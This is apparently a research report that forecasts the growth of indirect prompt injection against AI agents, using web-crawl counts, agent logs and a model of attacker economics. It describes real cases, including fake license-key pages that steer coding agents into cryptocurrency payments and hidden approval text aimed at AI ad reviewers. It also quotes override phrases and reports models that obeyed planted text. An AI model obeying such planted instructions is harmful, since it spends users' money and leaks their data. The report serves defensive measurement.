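# Forecasting the growth of planted instructions aimed at AI agents

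## What is being forecast and why the rate matters

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that reads outside content and takes actions, such as browsing, sending mail or paying for things. A planted instruction is text that someone other than the agent's user or developer puts where the agent will read it, intending the agent to obey it. Researchers have demonstrated attacks using planted instructions since 2023, and scans of the public web in 2025 and 2026 found a few real examples. The task is to forecast how often agents will encounter such text as the use of agents spreads, and how much harm it will cause.

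### Agents and the text they read

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review backed by 29 governments, describes agents as systems that use tools such as memory, a computer interface and a web browser to pursue goals, which users often state in ordinary language. Its example is Manus, a commercial agent that searches the web, writes software and makes purchases. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, adds that an agent works through many uncertain steps "with little to no human oversight". For example, someone who asks an agent to book a hotel may never look at the many web pages it read.

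Planted instructions are a problem because of how language models process text. A language model is a program that continues text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Before it produces anything, the software around it combines the developer's rules, the user's request, and whatever the agent has fetched so far into one long sequence. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the model has no inherent categories of "data" and "instruction". It only predicts the next token from all the preceding text, which includes any command in a fetched web page as well as the user's request.

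Engineers removed the same weakness from older technologies, but nobody has an equally dependable fix for language models. Telephone networks once carried control signals on the same line as voices, so a caller could whistle commands to the switch. *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes how the phone system ended this in the 1980s by moving the control signals to a separate channel. Databases had SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into an ordinary field on a web page. Programmers prevent it with parameterized queries, which pass the field's contents to the database as data, so the database never runs them as a command.

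Partial defenses exist. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) addresses a weakness of standard models, which represent a given token by the same list of numbers whether it belongs to an instruction or a document, and so have to work out its role from context. An earlier study had found no model that reliably kept instructions and documents apart. *ASIDE* rotates the numbers for every document token by a fixed angle, which marks the token's role from the model's first layer onward. Averaged across several small and mid-sized models, this cut the success rate of attacks from 14.7% to 4.9% on one standard test and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another.

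The method also assumes that the software can identify in advance which text is only data. That may hold for an email client, but it is less likely to hold for agents because, as *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) points out, the material they work with is full of instructions they are supposed to follow. A programmer who tells an agent to install software wants it to follow installation notes written by a stranger, so an agent that ignored every outside instruction would no longer be useful.

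### What a planted instruction looks like

*The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes a harmless example, an algebra quiz in a PDF with five printed questions and an optional challenge. The file's text layer, which software reads but people do not see, also contained a sixth question, which asked for the solution to t² − 11t + 24 = 0 with all steps shown. Howard gave the file to two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, and asked each for a complete answer sheet. Both solved the hidden question correctly (the roots are 3 and 8). Neither added anything when given a copy of the quiz without it.

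The hidden layer also told an AI solver to identify its provider and version, made a request involving a cryptographic signature, and asked for a line from *The Shining*. Neither assistant visibly complied with any of these. Codex said it was treating notes directed at AI as document content, not as instructions, but it still did the extra algebra. One run per assistant and version is too few to estimate a failure rate, but the test shows that an agent can reject instructions that look suspicious and still follow one that resembles its assigned task.

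The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022 and means overriding an AI application's instructions with one's own text. At first, people pictured a user typing that text into the chat window. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) showed that an outsider could attack other people's systems without direct access to them, by placing the text in material the application was likely to retrieve. The paper named this "indirect prompt injection" and demonstrated it on systems including Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could be steered by text on a web page that the reader could not see. In this report, "planted instruction" means the text used in such an attack. The US standards agency NIST uses a narrower term, "agent hijacking", for cases in which the text makes an agent take harmful actions.

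Greshake and colleagues also distinguish between leaving an instruction on a public page, where agents may come across it, and sending it to a chosen reader, for instance by email. An attacker who uses a public page may also use search-engine tricks to draw more agents to it. A scan of the web will not find instructions sent by email, so a count based on such a scan will leave them out. Attackers are already sending them. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails designed to manipulate AI assistants as well as their human readers.

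### Four quantities and the harm they add up to

People who say that attacks on agents are "rare" or "common" may have any of four different numbers in mind.

*Prevalence* is the share of pages, messages or sites that contain a planted instruction, and it depends heavily on which unit is counted. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) found one template, an order to ignore previous instructions and tell a story about some topic, on 1,463 pages from just two hosts. The template therefore looks far more common in a count of pages than in a count of hosts.

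The *encounter rate* is how often an agent at work reads a planted instruction, per task or per day. A page can contain such an instruction without the agent ever reading it. Saxton (2026), in *Hidden prompts in web content*, built a fake council page about bin collections and hid six instructions in it. Four reached the model as ordinary page text, but the text-extraction software left out the other two, which were in a code comment and an image's alternative text. An agent that keeps only the text of a page also misses much of what researchers find on the web. On more than half of the pages that Khodayari and colleagues collected, the planted text was in the HTTP headers, technical lines that a server sends ahead of the page.

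The *attack success rate* is the share of encounters in which the agent does what the planted instruction calls for. It depends on both the attack and the agent. Khodayari and colleagues took 100 planted texts from real pages and had 13 models summarize the pages in four formats. The models followed the planted text in 3.9% of runs on plain text and in 0.2% on the raw server response, partly because the raw files were so long that some models failed to produce a usable answer. Small models reading plain text followed it most often, in 8% of runs. The test covered only summarizing, not full agents at work. Purpose-built attacks can succeed far more often than planted text found on the web. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) cites a 2024 test in which an agent running on GPT-4 was vulnerable 24% to 47% of the time.

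*Harm per success* is the damage a successful attack does. Saxton's instructions ranged from having the agent tell the user that a £52 subscription was free, to having it email configuration files to an outside address. The maximum damage depends on the agent's tools. David C's rule is to picture the worst an attacker could do with direct access to them.

Multiplied together with the volume of work, these quantities give the expected harm:

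**expected harm per day = tasks per day × items read per task × prevalence among the items read × attack success rate × harm per success**

The first three terms make up the daily encounter rate. Here is the calculation for an example fleet of agents, with invented round numbers for every input.

| Quantity | Example fleet (invented) |
|---|---|
| Tasks per day | 1,000,000 |
| Pages read per task | 50 |
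| Planted instructions per million pages read | 10 |
| **Encounters per day** | **500** |
| Attack success rate | 1% |
| **Successes per day** | **5** |
| Average harm per success | $40 |
| **Expected harm per day** | **$200** |

The fleet reads 50 million pages a day. Agents encounter planted instructions in one task in 2,000, and one task in 200,000 ends in a successful attack. The figure of 10 affected pages per million is at least roughly realistic, since Khodayari and colleagues found about 8 per million in their sample of the web.

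Prevalence has to be measured among the items that agents actually read, which may differ a good deal from the web at large, and harm has to be averaged over only the attacks that succeed. Suppose that 9 of every 10 planted instructions in the example are pranks that cost nothing and work 1.1% of the time, while the tenth tries to steal $4,000 and works 0.1% of the time. The fleet then encounters 450 pranks and 50 attempted thefts a day. There are still 5 successes a day, but nearly all of them are pranks, and a theft succeeds about once in 20 days. The average loss is therefore $200 a day, as in the table. Averaging the harm over all planted instructions would give $400 apiece and a total of $2,000 a day, which is ten times too much. When attacks differ this widely, it is safer to calculate the product separately for each kind and add the results.

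### Which terms can grow

Four of the five terms can rise as people adopt agents, most obviously the number of tasks. The *Singapore Consensus* reports a sharp increase in deployment during 2025 that continued into 2026, and Perplexity (2026), an AI search company, says its agent systems have millions of users, so a fleet with a million tasks a day is plausible.

The number of items an agent reads per task should also rise as agents take on longer jobs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that the complexity of the software tasks agents can complete doubles about every seven months. The amount they read may not grow at the same rate, but an agent will usually read more outside text in a job that runs for days than in one that runs for minutes.

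Attackers determine how prevalent planted instructions are. Google scanned archived web pages and found 32% more malicious instructions in February 2026 than in November 2025. It expects attempts to grow in scale and sophistication, reasoning that attackers weigh costs against benefits, and that more capable agents are more valuable targets while automation makes attacks cheaper.

The harm from each successful attack depends on the powers people have given the agent. An agent that can only summarize will at worst mislead its user, but one with a wallet can lose money. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes sites, found by the security company Zscaler, with hidden text meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

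The success rate is the term most likely to fall. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* noted that prompt-injection success rates had declined over time as developers trained models to resist. Attackers can also improve their texts, so the fall is not guaranteed, and it might not be enough to keep harm from growing. If the other four terms each double and the success rate halves, the example fleet has 4,000 encounters and 20 successes a day, each costing $80, and expected harm is eight times what it was. To keep harm level, the success rate would have to drop to a sixteenth of its old value, about 0.06%.

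### Rates that hold still and rates that move

A rate is stationary if it stays the same over time, so that the past average is a fair guide to the future. The failure rate of a machine component comes close. If 2 in every 1,000 pump bearings of a certain age fail each year under a certain load, then about 2 in 1,000 will fail next year under the same conditions, and a longer record makes the estimate better. A non-stationary rate changes over time, so past averages do not describe the future. Burglary rates are non-stationary because burglars respond to locks, the price of stolen goods and what residents have just bought. A low burglary rate on a street over ten years may be a poor guide to the year after everyone there buys something worth stealing.

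Planted instructions belong in the same category as burglary. Suppose the example fleet now has 500 encounters a day and that the number doubles every six months (both figures are invented). The fleet then averaged about 270 a day over the past year and will average about 1,080 over the coming year. A forecaster who projects last year's average forward will be too low by a factor of four, no matter how carefully the fleet's operators counted.

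SQL injection went through a full cycle of this kind. According to David C, it was first described in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, when SQL was a core part of many websites but few of them had dealt with the risk. He attributes its rarity today to better defaults and better approaches. A forecast based on the average of past years would have been too low while SQL injection was growing and too high while it was declining. Forecasters who cannot rely on such an average often turn to a reference class, a set of past cases used as a starting point for forecasting a new one. Email spam, search-engine spam and malvertising (online advertising that delivers malware or scams) are natural candidates for planted instructions.

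The changing rate becomes a practical problem when someone has to decide whether an agent is safe enough to release. One tool for that decision is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The writer starts with a broad claim and breaks it down into smaller, testable ones. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), the top claim is that the expected harm from an AI assistant stays below a threshold. The paper covers misuse by users rather than text planted by outsiders, but the same form fits both. For planted instructions, the claim would be that the product of the five terms stays below the threshold, with evidence for each term. The attack rate enters that product through prevalence and the encounter rate. The argument starts from the attacker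 base rate, which describes the environment and is outside the developer's control. The misuse example has a related difficulty, because safeguards may hold up less well as the pool of adversaries grows, so it bounds the risk only one month ahead.

If the threshold for the example fleet is $1,000 a day, the case passes at $200 a day with a fivefold margin. If encounters double every six months and nothing else changes, that margin is gone in about 14 months.

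## Measured levels and trends, 2025 to 2026

The six-month doubling time in the last calculation is invented. Real figures come mostly from two scans of the public web published in April 2026, some narrower scans since then, and the records of one browser agent. They give a decent estimate of how common planted instructions were in late 2025, but a much less certain one of how fast the number is growing, if it is growing at all.

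### The October 2025 crawl

The largest count is by Khodayari and colleagues. It covers 1.2 billion URLs on 24.8 million hosts, roughly half of the October 2025 snapshot from Common Crawl, a public archive that releases a new snapshot of the web about once a month.

Running a language model over that many pages would have cost too much, so the researchers searched for fixed phrases. They collected wordings from research papers, industry reports and public demonstrations, then swapped in synonyms (such as "commands" for "instructions") to bring the total to 3,963. The search produced 27,860 matches, most of them in harmless text such as tutorials, code samples and news stories about prompt injection. Two reviewers sorted the matches by whether the text worked as an instruction to a machine or only discussed one, often handling matches with the same surrounding markup as a group. They kept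 12,075 matches (43%), which were on 9,676 pages across 285 hosts.

That gives the figure of about 8 pages per million, or one page in 124,000. Counted by host, the rate is one in 87,000. The researchers call this a lower bound because a phrase search misses unusual wordings, most languages other than English, and text inside images.

Site operators had put 81% of the planted texts in this sample on their own pages. Another 18% were in material that outsiders supply to a platform, such as job postings, and under 2% were in comments and other user posts. Planted text was less common on the 10,000 most popular sites than on lower-ranked ones, and was clearly concentrated between ranks 100,000 and 1,000,000. An agent that visits only well-known sites should encounter fewer than 8 affected pages per million.

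To study the aims of the planted texts, the researchers added pages from Censys and Shodan, two services that scan machines connected to the internet. They retrieved only pages that matched a phrase, so the added pages can't be used to estimate prevalence. With these pages, the collection contains 15,387 planted texts on 11,722 pages. A text can have more than one aim, so the rows below add up to more than the total.

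| Aim | Planted texts | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt or degrade the AI system | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Keep personal or copyrighted material from being reused | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Expose visitors that are AI systems | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override the task, purpose unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Nearly all the disruptive texts are instructions to produce junk, such as random numbers or one word repeated forever, but 157 contain the kind of commands that delete files or database tables. Texts meant to expose AI visitors typically contain an instruction to include a particular word in a reply, so that a forum or sign-up form can catch them. Many of the people planting instructions are therefore defending their own content against scrapers, and would not think of themselves as attackers.

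Few planted instructions are meant to steal data. Of the 13 that are, nine try to get the system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model) and four try to get secrets. If the same proportion held across the crawl, planted text meant to steal data would appear on about 7 pages per billion. A forecast of data theft that starts from 8 pages per million would start about a thousand times too high.

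The texts are also repetitive. The researchers sorted them into 363 templates, 54 of which account for 95% of the collection. One template, an order to return a fixed string indefinitely, appears on 1,018 of the 2,042 hosts. A rise in the host count may therefore not reflect any change in what attackers are doing, since one widely copied server configuration could double it.

In the summarizing trials described earlier, the models followed the planted text in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. Small open models accounted for 50 of the 81 and followed the text in 4.2% of their runs. The rate was 1.2% for large open models and 0.6% for both medium-sized open models and closed commercial ones. The closed models flagged the text in a quarter of their runs, and the small open models in a twentieth. In six runs, a model warned about the planted text and then obeyed it. The trials covered a single set of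 texts and models, so they show the level of the attack success rate but not its trend.

### What the 32% can bear

Google also used Common Crawl, but compared several snapshots. Its researchers searched for common phrases, used Gemini to classify the intent of each match, and reviewed the results by hand. They sorted the results into pranks, helpful guidance for AI summaries, search promotion, attempts to keep AI agents away, and a malicious category covering data theft and destruction. The theft attempts were few and crude, and the researchers saw no significant use of the more advanced methods that security specialists had published in 2025. The 32% rise from November 2025 to February 2026 applies to the malicious category alone and is the only growth figure in the post.

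A 32% increase each quarter compounds to a factor of 1.32⁴, or about 3.0, a year. The doubling time is 3 × ln 2 ÷ ln 1.32, or 7.5 months, which is not far from the invented figure of six. But the estimate extrapolates a single three-month change to a whole year, and Google's post gives no counts, so we can't tell how much of the change is due to chance.

Growth measured from small counts is much less certain than growth measured from large ones. For two independent counts *a* and *b*, the standard error of the logarithm of their ratio is roughly √(1/*a* + 1/*b*). The table applies this formula to three hypothetical pairs of counts, each showing a 32% rise.

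| Hypothetical counts | 95% interval for the quarter | Same interval compounded to a year |
|---|---|---|
| 25 and 33 | 0.78 to 2.2 times | 0.38 to 24 times |
| 100 and 132 | 1.02 to 1.71 times | 1.07 to 8.6 times |
| 1,000 and 1,320 | 1.22 to 1.43 times | 2.2 to 4.2 times |

If the counts were about a hundred, the data would be consistent with anything from almost no growth to a more than eightfold rise in a year. If the counts were a few dozen, the data would also be consistent with a steep decline.

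Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because the formula assumes that detections are independent, but planted text appears in clusters. Khodayari and colleagues found one template on 548 pages of a single host. If Google counted pages, one site owner editing a page layout could account for the entire increase.

The 32% increase may also partly reflect differences in snapshot size. Google describes it as a relative increase in detections and puts each snapshot at 2 to 3 billion pages, but does not specify whether it adjusted for size. If the earlier snapshot had 2 billion pages and the later one had 3 billion, a raw count would rise by half even if the web had not changed. Adjusting for size would avoid that problem, though the crawler could still have visited a different mix of sites.

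The 32% is some evidence that malicious planted text became more common over that winter, but very little evidence of how fast. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* covered Google's post and examples from live pages that the security company Forcepoint published the same week. It described the open web as "slowly but surely filling up" with traps for agents. "Slowly" may be right, but there is little evidence yet for either "slowly" or "surely".

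### A ceiling from archived pages

Persistence data from Khodayari and colleagues allow a different estimate. For the Common Crawl pages that contained planted text in October 2025, they looked up Internet Archive copies from as close as possible to 3, 6 and 12 months earlier. They retrieved copies of 8,620 pages for the 12-month mark, and 5,672 of those copies already contained planted text.

So among these pages, 8,620 carried the text in October 2025 and 5,672 carried it a year before. Dividing gives 1.52, which looks like growth of about half in a year. It is really a ceiling on growth, because the researchers started from pages that had the text at the end of the period. A page that carried planted text in 2024 and then dropped it, or vanished from the web, could never enter their sample. If R is the number of such pages, then:

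**growth over the year = 8,620 ÷ (5,672 + R)**

Any removal makes the true figure smaller than 1.52. There would have been no growth if R were 2,948, which would mean that about 34% of the pages that carried planted text in October 2024 had lost it within the year.

Removal on that scale is quite possible. In January 2026 the researchers rechecked the pages where the text was in an ordinary HTML element, and 1,583 of the 4,608 texts were gone, again 34%, after only about three months. Listings had expired and forms had changed. A few sites may have been hiding the text from an automated browser, although the researchers also checked by hand in a normal one. The recheck did not cover text in server headers, about half of the collection, which may well last longer. Still, the total could have been flat or falling between 2024 and 2025 without the look-back showing it.

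The ceiling is uncertain because 1,056 pages had no archived copy at the 12-month mark. The researchers think most of these were new or short-lived. The ceiling rises to 9,676 ÷ 5,672, or 1.71, if none of them carried planted text a year earlier, and falls to 1.44 if all of them did. The higher figure probably overstates growth. For example, when a job board replaces one batch of postings with another of the same size, every new posting has a new address and looks like an addition, while the old postings are no longer visible.

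| Look-back from October 2025 | Archived pages | Already had planted text | Ceiling on growth | Ceiling if unarchived pages had none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 9,236 | 8,600 | 1.07 times | 1.13 times |
| 6 months | 8,896 | 6,877 | 1.29 times | 1.41 times |
| 12 months | 8,620 | 5,672 | 1.52 times | 1.71 times |

Planted text grew by at most 7% to 13% in the three months before October 2025. This appears to conflict with Google's figure of 32% growth in the three months after November.

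But the look-back covers planted text of every kind, most of which is pranks, junk and defensive notices, whereas the 32% covers only text meant to steal or destroy. Data-theft texts and destructive commands together make up about 1.1% of the collection by Khodayari and colleagues. If they tripled in number in a year and everything else stayed constant, the total would rise by about 2%, too little to notice. The two estimates also cover different periods. Both can be true, and the ceiling of 1.5 does not apply to the growth of the dangerous texts, which contribute most of the expected harm and have the fewest observations.

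### Later counts

No repeat of either scan seems to have been published. Google said in April that it would cover social media in a separate study, since Common Crawl skips sites with login walls, but that study does not seem to have been published either. The scans published since then cover particular places.

*Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026) reports a scan by the security company Signals Corps of 217 million HTTP responses, a tenth of Common Crawl's September 2026 snapshot. The scan found 7,959 sites that sent a header written for AI systems. Nearly all of these headers pointed to other resources, such as an llms.txt file, in which a site describes itself to language models. Only 30 sites sent an attempted injection, and 22 of those attempts were pranks.

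A week later, Signals Corps reported finding two injection attempts in the llms.txt files themselves, across 113,457 sites. That is strikingly few, since these files exist for AI to read and would be an obvious place to plant instructions.

In half of the October 2025 snapshot, Khodayari and colleagues found 179 hosts whose operators had planted text, in headers or elsewhere. The 30 sites found in a tenth of a later snapshot do not suggest explosive growth, but the two counts cannot be used to calculate a growth rate. Scanning five times as many pages finds fewer than five times as many sites, because many of the extra pages belong to sites already counted.

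Andrews also tested whether agents act on such headers. Three Claude models running in the coding tool Claude Code noticed the planted text and ignored it by default, but they complied in seven of nine runs when the user asked them to follow whatever instructions the site gave.

The closest thing to a continuous series comes from *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which used pages that a deployed browser agent had read between September 1, 2025 and September 21, 2026. Most of the researchers work at Perplexity. They started with every page that the agent's injection detector had flagged, about 603,000, and added a daily sample of up to 3,000 pages that matched suspicious phrases. Three language models then voted twice each on whether a page contained an attempt to redirect the agent, and the researchers kept pages with at least four yes votes out of six. That left 58,036 pages,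 or about 150 per day.

After further filtering, the researchers counted each distinct text once, on the date it first appeared. The daily averages below are their counts divided by the number of days.

| Period | New planted texts | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 1,573 | 52 |
| October to December 2025 | 13,500 | 147 |
| January to March 2026 | 4,281 | 48 |
| April to June 2026 | 7,437 | 82 |
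| July 1 to September 21, 2026 | 3,761 | 45 |

The counts do not rise steadily. They peak in late 2025, and the last period is slightly below the first. These figures do not establish a decline, because the paper does not give the number of pages the agent read in each quarter. If use of the agent fell by half, so would the count, all else equal. Each text is also counted only once, so an attacker who puts the same sentence on a million pages adds one to the table. The early counts also include texts that were already in circulation when the record began. The data support little more than the conclusion that new wordings did not triple over the year, unless the agent was reading far fewer pages or its detector was missing far more.

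The same data are more informative about where planted text turns up. Of the 32,187 examples from live pages in the finished collection, 5,342 came from shared documents, 1,389 from code repositories, 651 from email and 624 from social feeds. About a third came from shared documents, email, social feeds, social profiles and web apps, which a public crawl covers badly or not at all. Chen and colleagues do not break these categories down by quarter, so there is a rough level for email and code repositories but still no trend.

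The aims look much more malicious than on the open web. In the full benchmark, about five-sixths of which comes from live pages, 43% of the texts seek an unauthorized action, 34% seek to disrupt the task, and 18% seek to extract data. In the web scan, data theft made up less than 0.1%. Some of this gap is probably real, since an agent working in someone's mailbox or documents has access to data worth stealing. Some of it must come from the method, because a detector built to catch attacks picks out menacing text, and language models assigned the labels.

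Despite their more harmful aims, the texts rarely work as written. When Chen and colleagues replayed them against seven agents, the texts succeeded on 0.5% to 4% of 1,024 tasks, similar to the 1.6% in the summarizing trials. An automated attacker that could revise the text after each failure, with up to 64 attempts, succeeded on 31% to 95%. The low success rate in the field is therefore due in good part to how little effort goes into the texts, and it could rise without any new weakness in the agents.

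An agent skill is a package of instructions, often with code, that a user adds to an agent to give it a new ability. Malicious skills overlap with planted instructions, since a stranger writes text that the agent is supposed to obey. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) draws on 35,878 submitted skills, and Signals Corps scanned 81,535 on the public registry ClawHub. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that Zenity Labs found attackers cloning legitimate skills and adding code to steal credentials later. One family of such skills had 1.7 million downloads.

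These numbers are large, but they can't be read as a trend because each comes from a different collection with its own definition of malicious. ClawHub also began blocking releases it judges malicious after a malware campaign, so a scan of what remains on the registry reflects the filter at least as much as attackers' activity. As the Zenity case shows, a one-time scan can also miss skills that turn malicious in a later update.

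### How a count can drift away from the truth

A measurement that misses half of all planted text can still track growth accurately, as long as the share it misses stays constant.

Fixed phrase lists are the most likely source of error in measured growth. In the collection of Khodayari and colleagues, 99% of the texts explicitly try to override the model's task, compared with 11% in the benchmark of Chen and colleagues. The 99% figure is partly a result of searching for phrases like "ignore previous instructions". Texts that try to give the agent a new role rose from 21% of new examples in late 2025 to 35% in the third quarter of 2026, and combinations of technique, placement and goal that the agent had never met before kept appearing throughout the year. If attackers move away from the wordings on the list, repeating a scan with the same list will understate growth and could even show a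 decline.

It is just as easy to overcount planted instructions. Ordinary businesses now write for agents, and thousands of sites have llms.txt files that a careless filter would count. Besides the 7,959 sites that addressed AI systems in their headers, Andrews found 1,709 more that matched the search terms but had nothing to do with AI. Unless someone checks the matches, growth in agent-friendly websites would look like growth in attacks.

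Cloaking, in which a server shows different visitors different versions of a page, could also hide attacks from public crawls. An attacker could serve the planted text only to AI agents and give crawlers a clean page. Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge that they would miss this. Servers can already distinguish between visitors. In the header scan, 139 sites sent a header recording whether they had classified the visitor as an AI bot, and 136 of them had classified Common Crawl's crawler as one. If cloaking catches on, counts from public crawls could drop even as the attacks become more professional. Logs of what an agent actually read are harder to distort this way, which is a good reason to collect more of them.

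A changing sample can produce a trend by itself. *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Keane, 2026) studied Moltbook, a social network whose members are AI agents. The share of items containing an injection was 18.85% in an initial collection and 10.07% in a larger one. Keane attributes the difference to the timing of the samples and to one very active account, so charting the two figures as a trend would misleadingly show the problem nearly halving. The 18.85% must also rest on a smaller base than the full initial collection, where 4,209 injections among 47,735 items would be 8.8%. Measured on that full base, the share rises slightly between the two collections, from 8.8% to 10.07%.

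### Live campaigns and missing incidents

Individual cases show more about who is behind the pages than page counts do. By mid-2026, security companies had documented several cases that were plainly criminal.

*Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Palo Alto Networks' research arm, Unit 42, describes a scam page selling "military glasses" at a fake discount. The page contained hidden text for AI ad reviewers, with a claim that a compliance team had already validated the ad and the word "APPROVED" repeated. Unit 42 first reported the page in December 2025 and believes it was the first detected attempt to get past an AI ad reviewer. It also found live pages meant to trigger payments, destroy data or push a phishing site in search results. Unit 42 grades such texts by the attacker's intent, from low (pranks and anti-scraping notices) to critical (such as destroying data), because it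 has little data on which ones succeed. It knows of no confirmed case in which the trick worked on an AI ad reviewer in actual use.

The two campaigns Zscaler documented, which Mascellino reported in July 2026, targeted agents working for ordinary users. In one, attackers used a fake documentation page for a Python library to tell coding agents that fixing an error required a $3 license key, and gave them steps for paying the attackers' cryptocurrency wallet. In the other, attackers imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and told agents to treat the fake site as the authoritative one. In both cases the attackers had first pushed their pages up the search rankings.

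Zscaler then ran its own agent on the pages with 26 models. Four of them, about 15%, made the payment. Two others rated the fake DeBank site as legitimate, but only when they had no trusted reference for the real one. The payment rate was roughly ten times the rate at which models followed the texts from the October 2025 crawl. The comparison is loose because the tasks differ and the sample is small, but plausibility may help explain the gap, since a demand for a license key in the middle of a coding job is much more believable than an order to recite random numbers.

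Attackers also target the AI systems that review their submissions. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the company found scripts on its own platform containing text meant to manipulate its AI detection systems. Some of the malicious skills that VirusTotal examined hide their instructions from reviewers. An automated reviewer will almost certainly read a submitted ad or script, while an agent may never visit an obscure web page where an attacker has planted text. Attacks on automated review can therefore have a high encounter rate while barely affecting prevalence on the web.

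Underhill (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that by August 2026 criminals were developing tools for planting instructions. These cases show that the attackers exist and mean harm, but they cannot be used to estimate the rate of attacks, because companies publish the examples they find interesting and the number published depends on how many researchers are looking.

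Recorded incidents remain few. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used rankings of software risks, released a new top ten for language model applications on August 4, 2026. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports that security practitioners ranked prompt injection first for the third year in a row, but that OWASP noted it would not have made the list on incident numbers alone. Prompt injection includes direct attacks by users as well as planted text, so incidents involving planted text must be fewer still.

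OWASP says the public count understates the risk because security teams fight injection hard, so few clean exploits reach a public database. That may be right, but the count would also be low if few people were seriously trying, and the crude texts in the web scans fit that explanation at least as well. A rising count wouldn't show which explanation is correct. If OWASP is right, the number of recorded incidents depends on how hard teams are defending, and it could rise because attackers are more active or because many new users have deployed agents with weaker protection.

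## When attacking agents starts to pay

If few people are seriously trying to attack agents, one likely reason is that other crimes pay better. Planted instructions are worthwhile for a criminal who wants money only if they earn more than they cost and more than the same effort would earn from defrauding people, for example through phishing emails or fake shops.

### The attacker's arithmetic

The first condition is:

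**N × s × v > C**

Here N is the number of times agents read the planted text, s is the attack success rate, v is the attacker's gain from each success, and C is the cost of making the text and placing it where agents will read it. The second condition is that the profit, N × s × v − C, exceeds what the attacker could have made by spending the same time and money on attacking people.

The gain v measures what the attacker earns, which can differ from the harm per success. An agent that deletes a company's database does a lot of harm but usually earns the attacker nothing. These conditions therefore help predict theft and fraud, but are of very little use for predicting pranks or vandalism.

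In July 2026, the security company Proofpoint reported in *Notes from Underground* that criminals were advertising software that generates planted instructions, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. The table shows how many encounters a month an attacker would need to recover that $150 at three success rates: 0.1%, 1.6% (the rate at which models followed texts from the October 2025 crawl), and roughly 15% (the share of models that paid in Zscaler's test of a fake $3 license key).

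| Gain per success | 0.1% succeed | 1.6% succeed | 15% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | 50,000 | 3,125 | 334 |
| $100 | 1,500 | 94 | 10 |
| $1,000 | 150 | 10 | 1 |

The subscription is a trivial expense for anyone who can steal more than a few dollars at a time. Other costs matter more. Attackers may have to push their pages up the search rankings, as they did in both Zscaler campaigns, and they have to replace pages that get taken down and turn whatever they steal into money. If an attacker values a month of work at $3,000, every number in the table goes up by a factor of 21.

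### How agents change the terms

Adoption raises N, but published figures such as Perplexity's millions of users show only roughly how much. An attacker needs to know how many agents with powers worth abusing will read a particular page or message. Counts of AI traffic can overstate this number because they may include crawlers such as Common Crawl's, which copy pages for an archive and can't make purchases.

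N also depends on how easily attackers can reach agents. The security company F-Secure attributed a wave of malware on Apple's Macs to market share multiplied by an easy way of reaching users, namely poisoned results in Google's image search. Many people put the wave down to the Mac's growing market share alone. F-Secure expected it to end if Google fixed the search results. A new way of getting text in front of agents could likewise raise N quickly, and closing it could lower N just as fast, even if the number of agents stayed the same.

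Attackers have usually had the most trouble with the gain per success. Herley's *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, an article on the economics of online crime, argues that turning access into money is much harder than it looks. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so a thief with a stolen bank password needs a "money mule", someone who accepts the reversible transfer and sends the money on by a route that can't be reversed. Mules are scarce and last for only one or two jobs, which is one reason stolen credentials have sold for fractions of a penny on the dollar.

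Access to a whole computer is not worth much either. Herley cites a market that paid $100 to $180 per thousand compromised machines in developed countries, or 10 to 18 cents each. Flashback, a malicious program for Macs, seems to have earned less per machine. It infected around 700,000 Macs in April 2012, according to *Musings* (2012), a column in the magazine ;login:. MacRumors' *Security Firm Symantec Analyzes the Profitability of the OSX.Flashback Botnet* (2012) reports that Flashback displayed over 10 million ads in three weeks and got nearly 400,000 clicks, worth $14,000. That is about 2 cents per infected Mac. Symantec had earlier estimated that the scheme could make up to $10,000 a day, or 15 times as much over three weeks.

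An agent with payment powers removes much of this difficulty. If it pays in cryptocurrency, as requested on the fake license page, no bank can reverse the transfer and the attacker needs no mule. An agent already logged in to a shop or mailbox with stored credentials acts from the user's own account, so the attacker doesn't have to steal a password or get past a check for logins from unusual places. A bank may still stop a transfer to a stranger, and a developer can cap v by requiring the user to confirm each payment.

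Agents may also do some of the attacker's work. Herley distinguishes attacks that take little extra effort for each added target, such as mass phishing, from attacks that must be tailored to each victim, such as a con built around one person's life. Most kinds of attack need that individual effort, so criminals can't run them on millions of people. But an agent with access to someone's files can search them for the attacker, at the victim's expense. In one sample from Proofpoint's study, the planted instruction is to send every spreadsheet to an outside address, so the attacker doesn't need to know in advance which victims have valuable ones.

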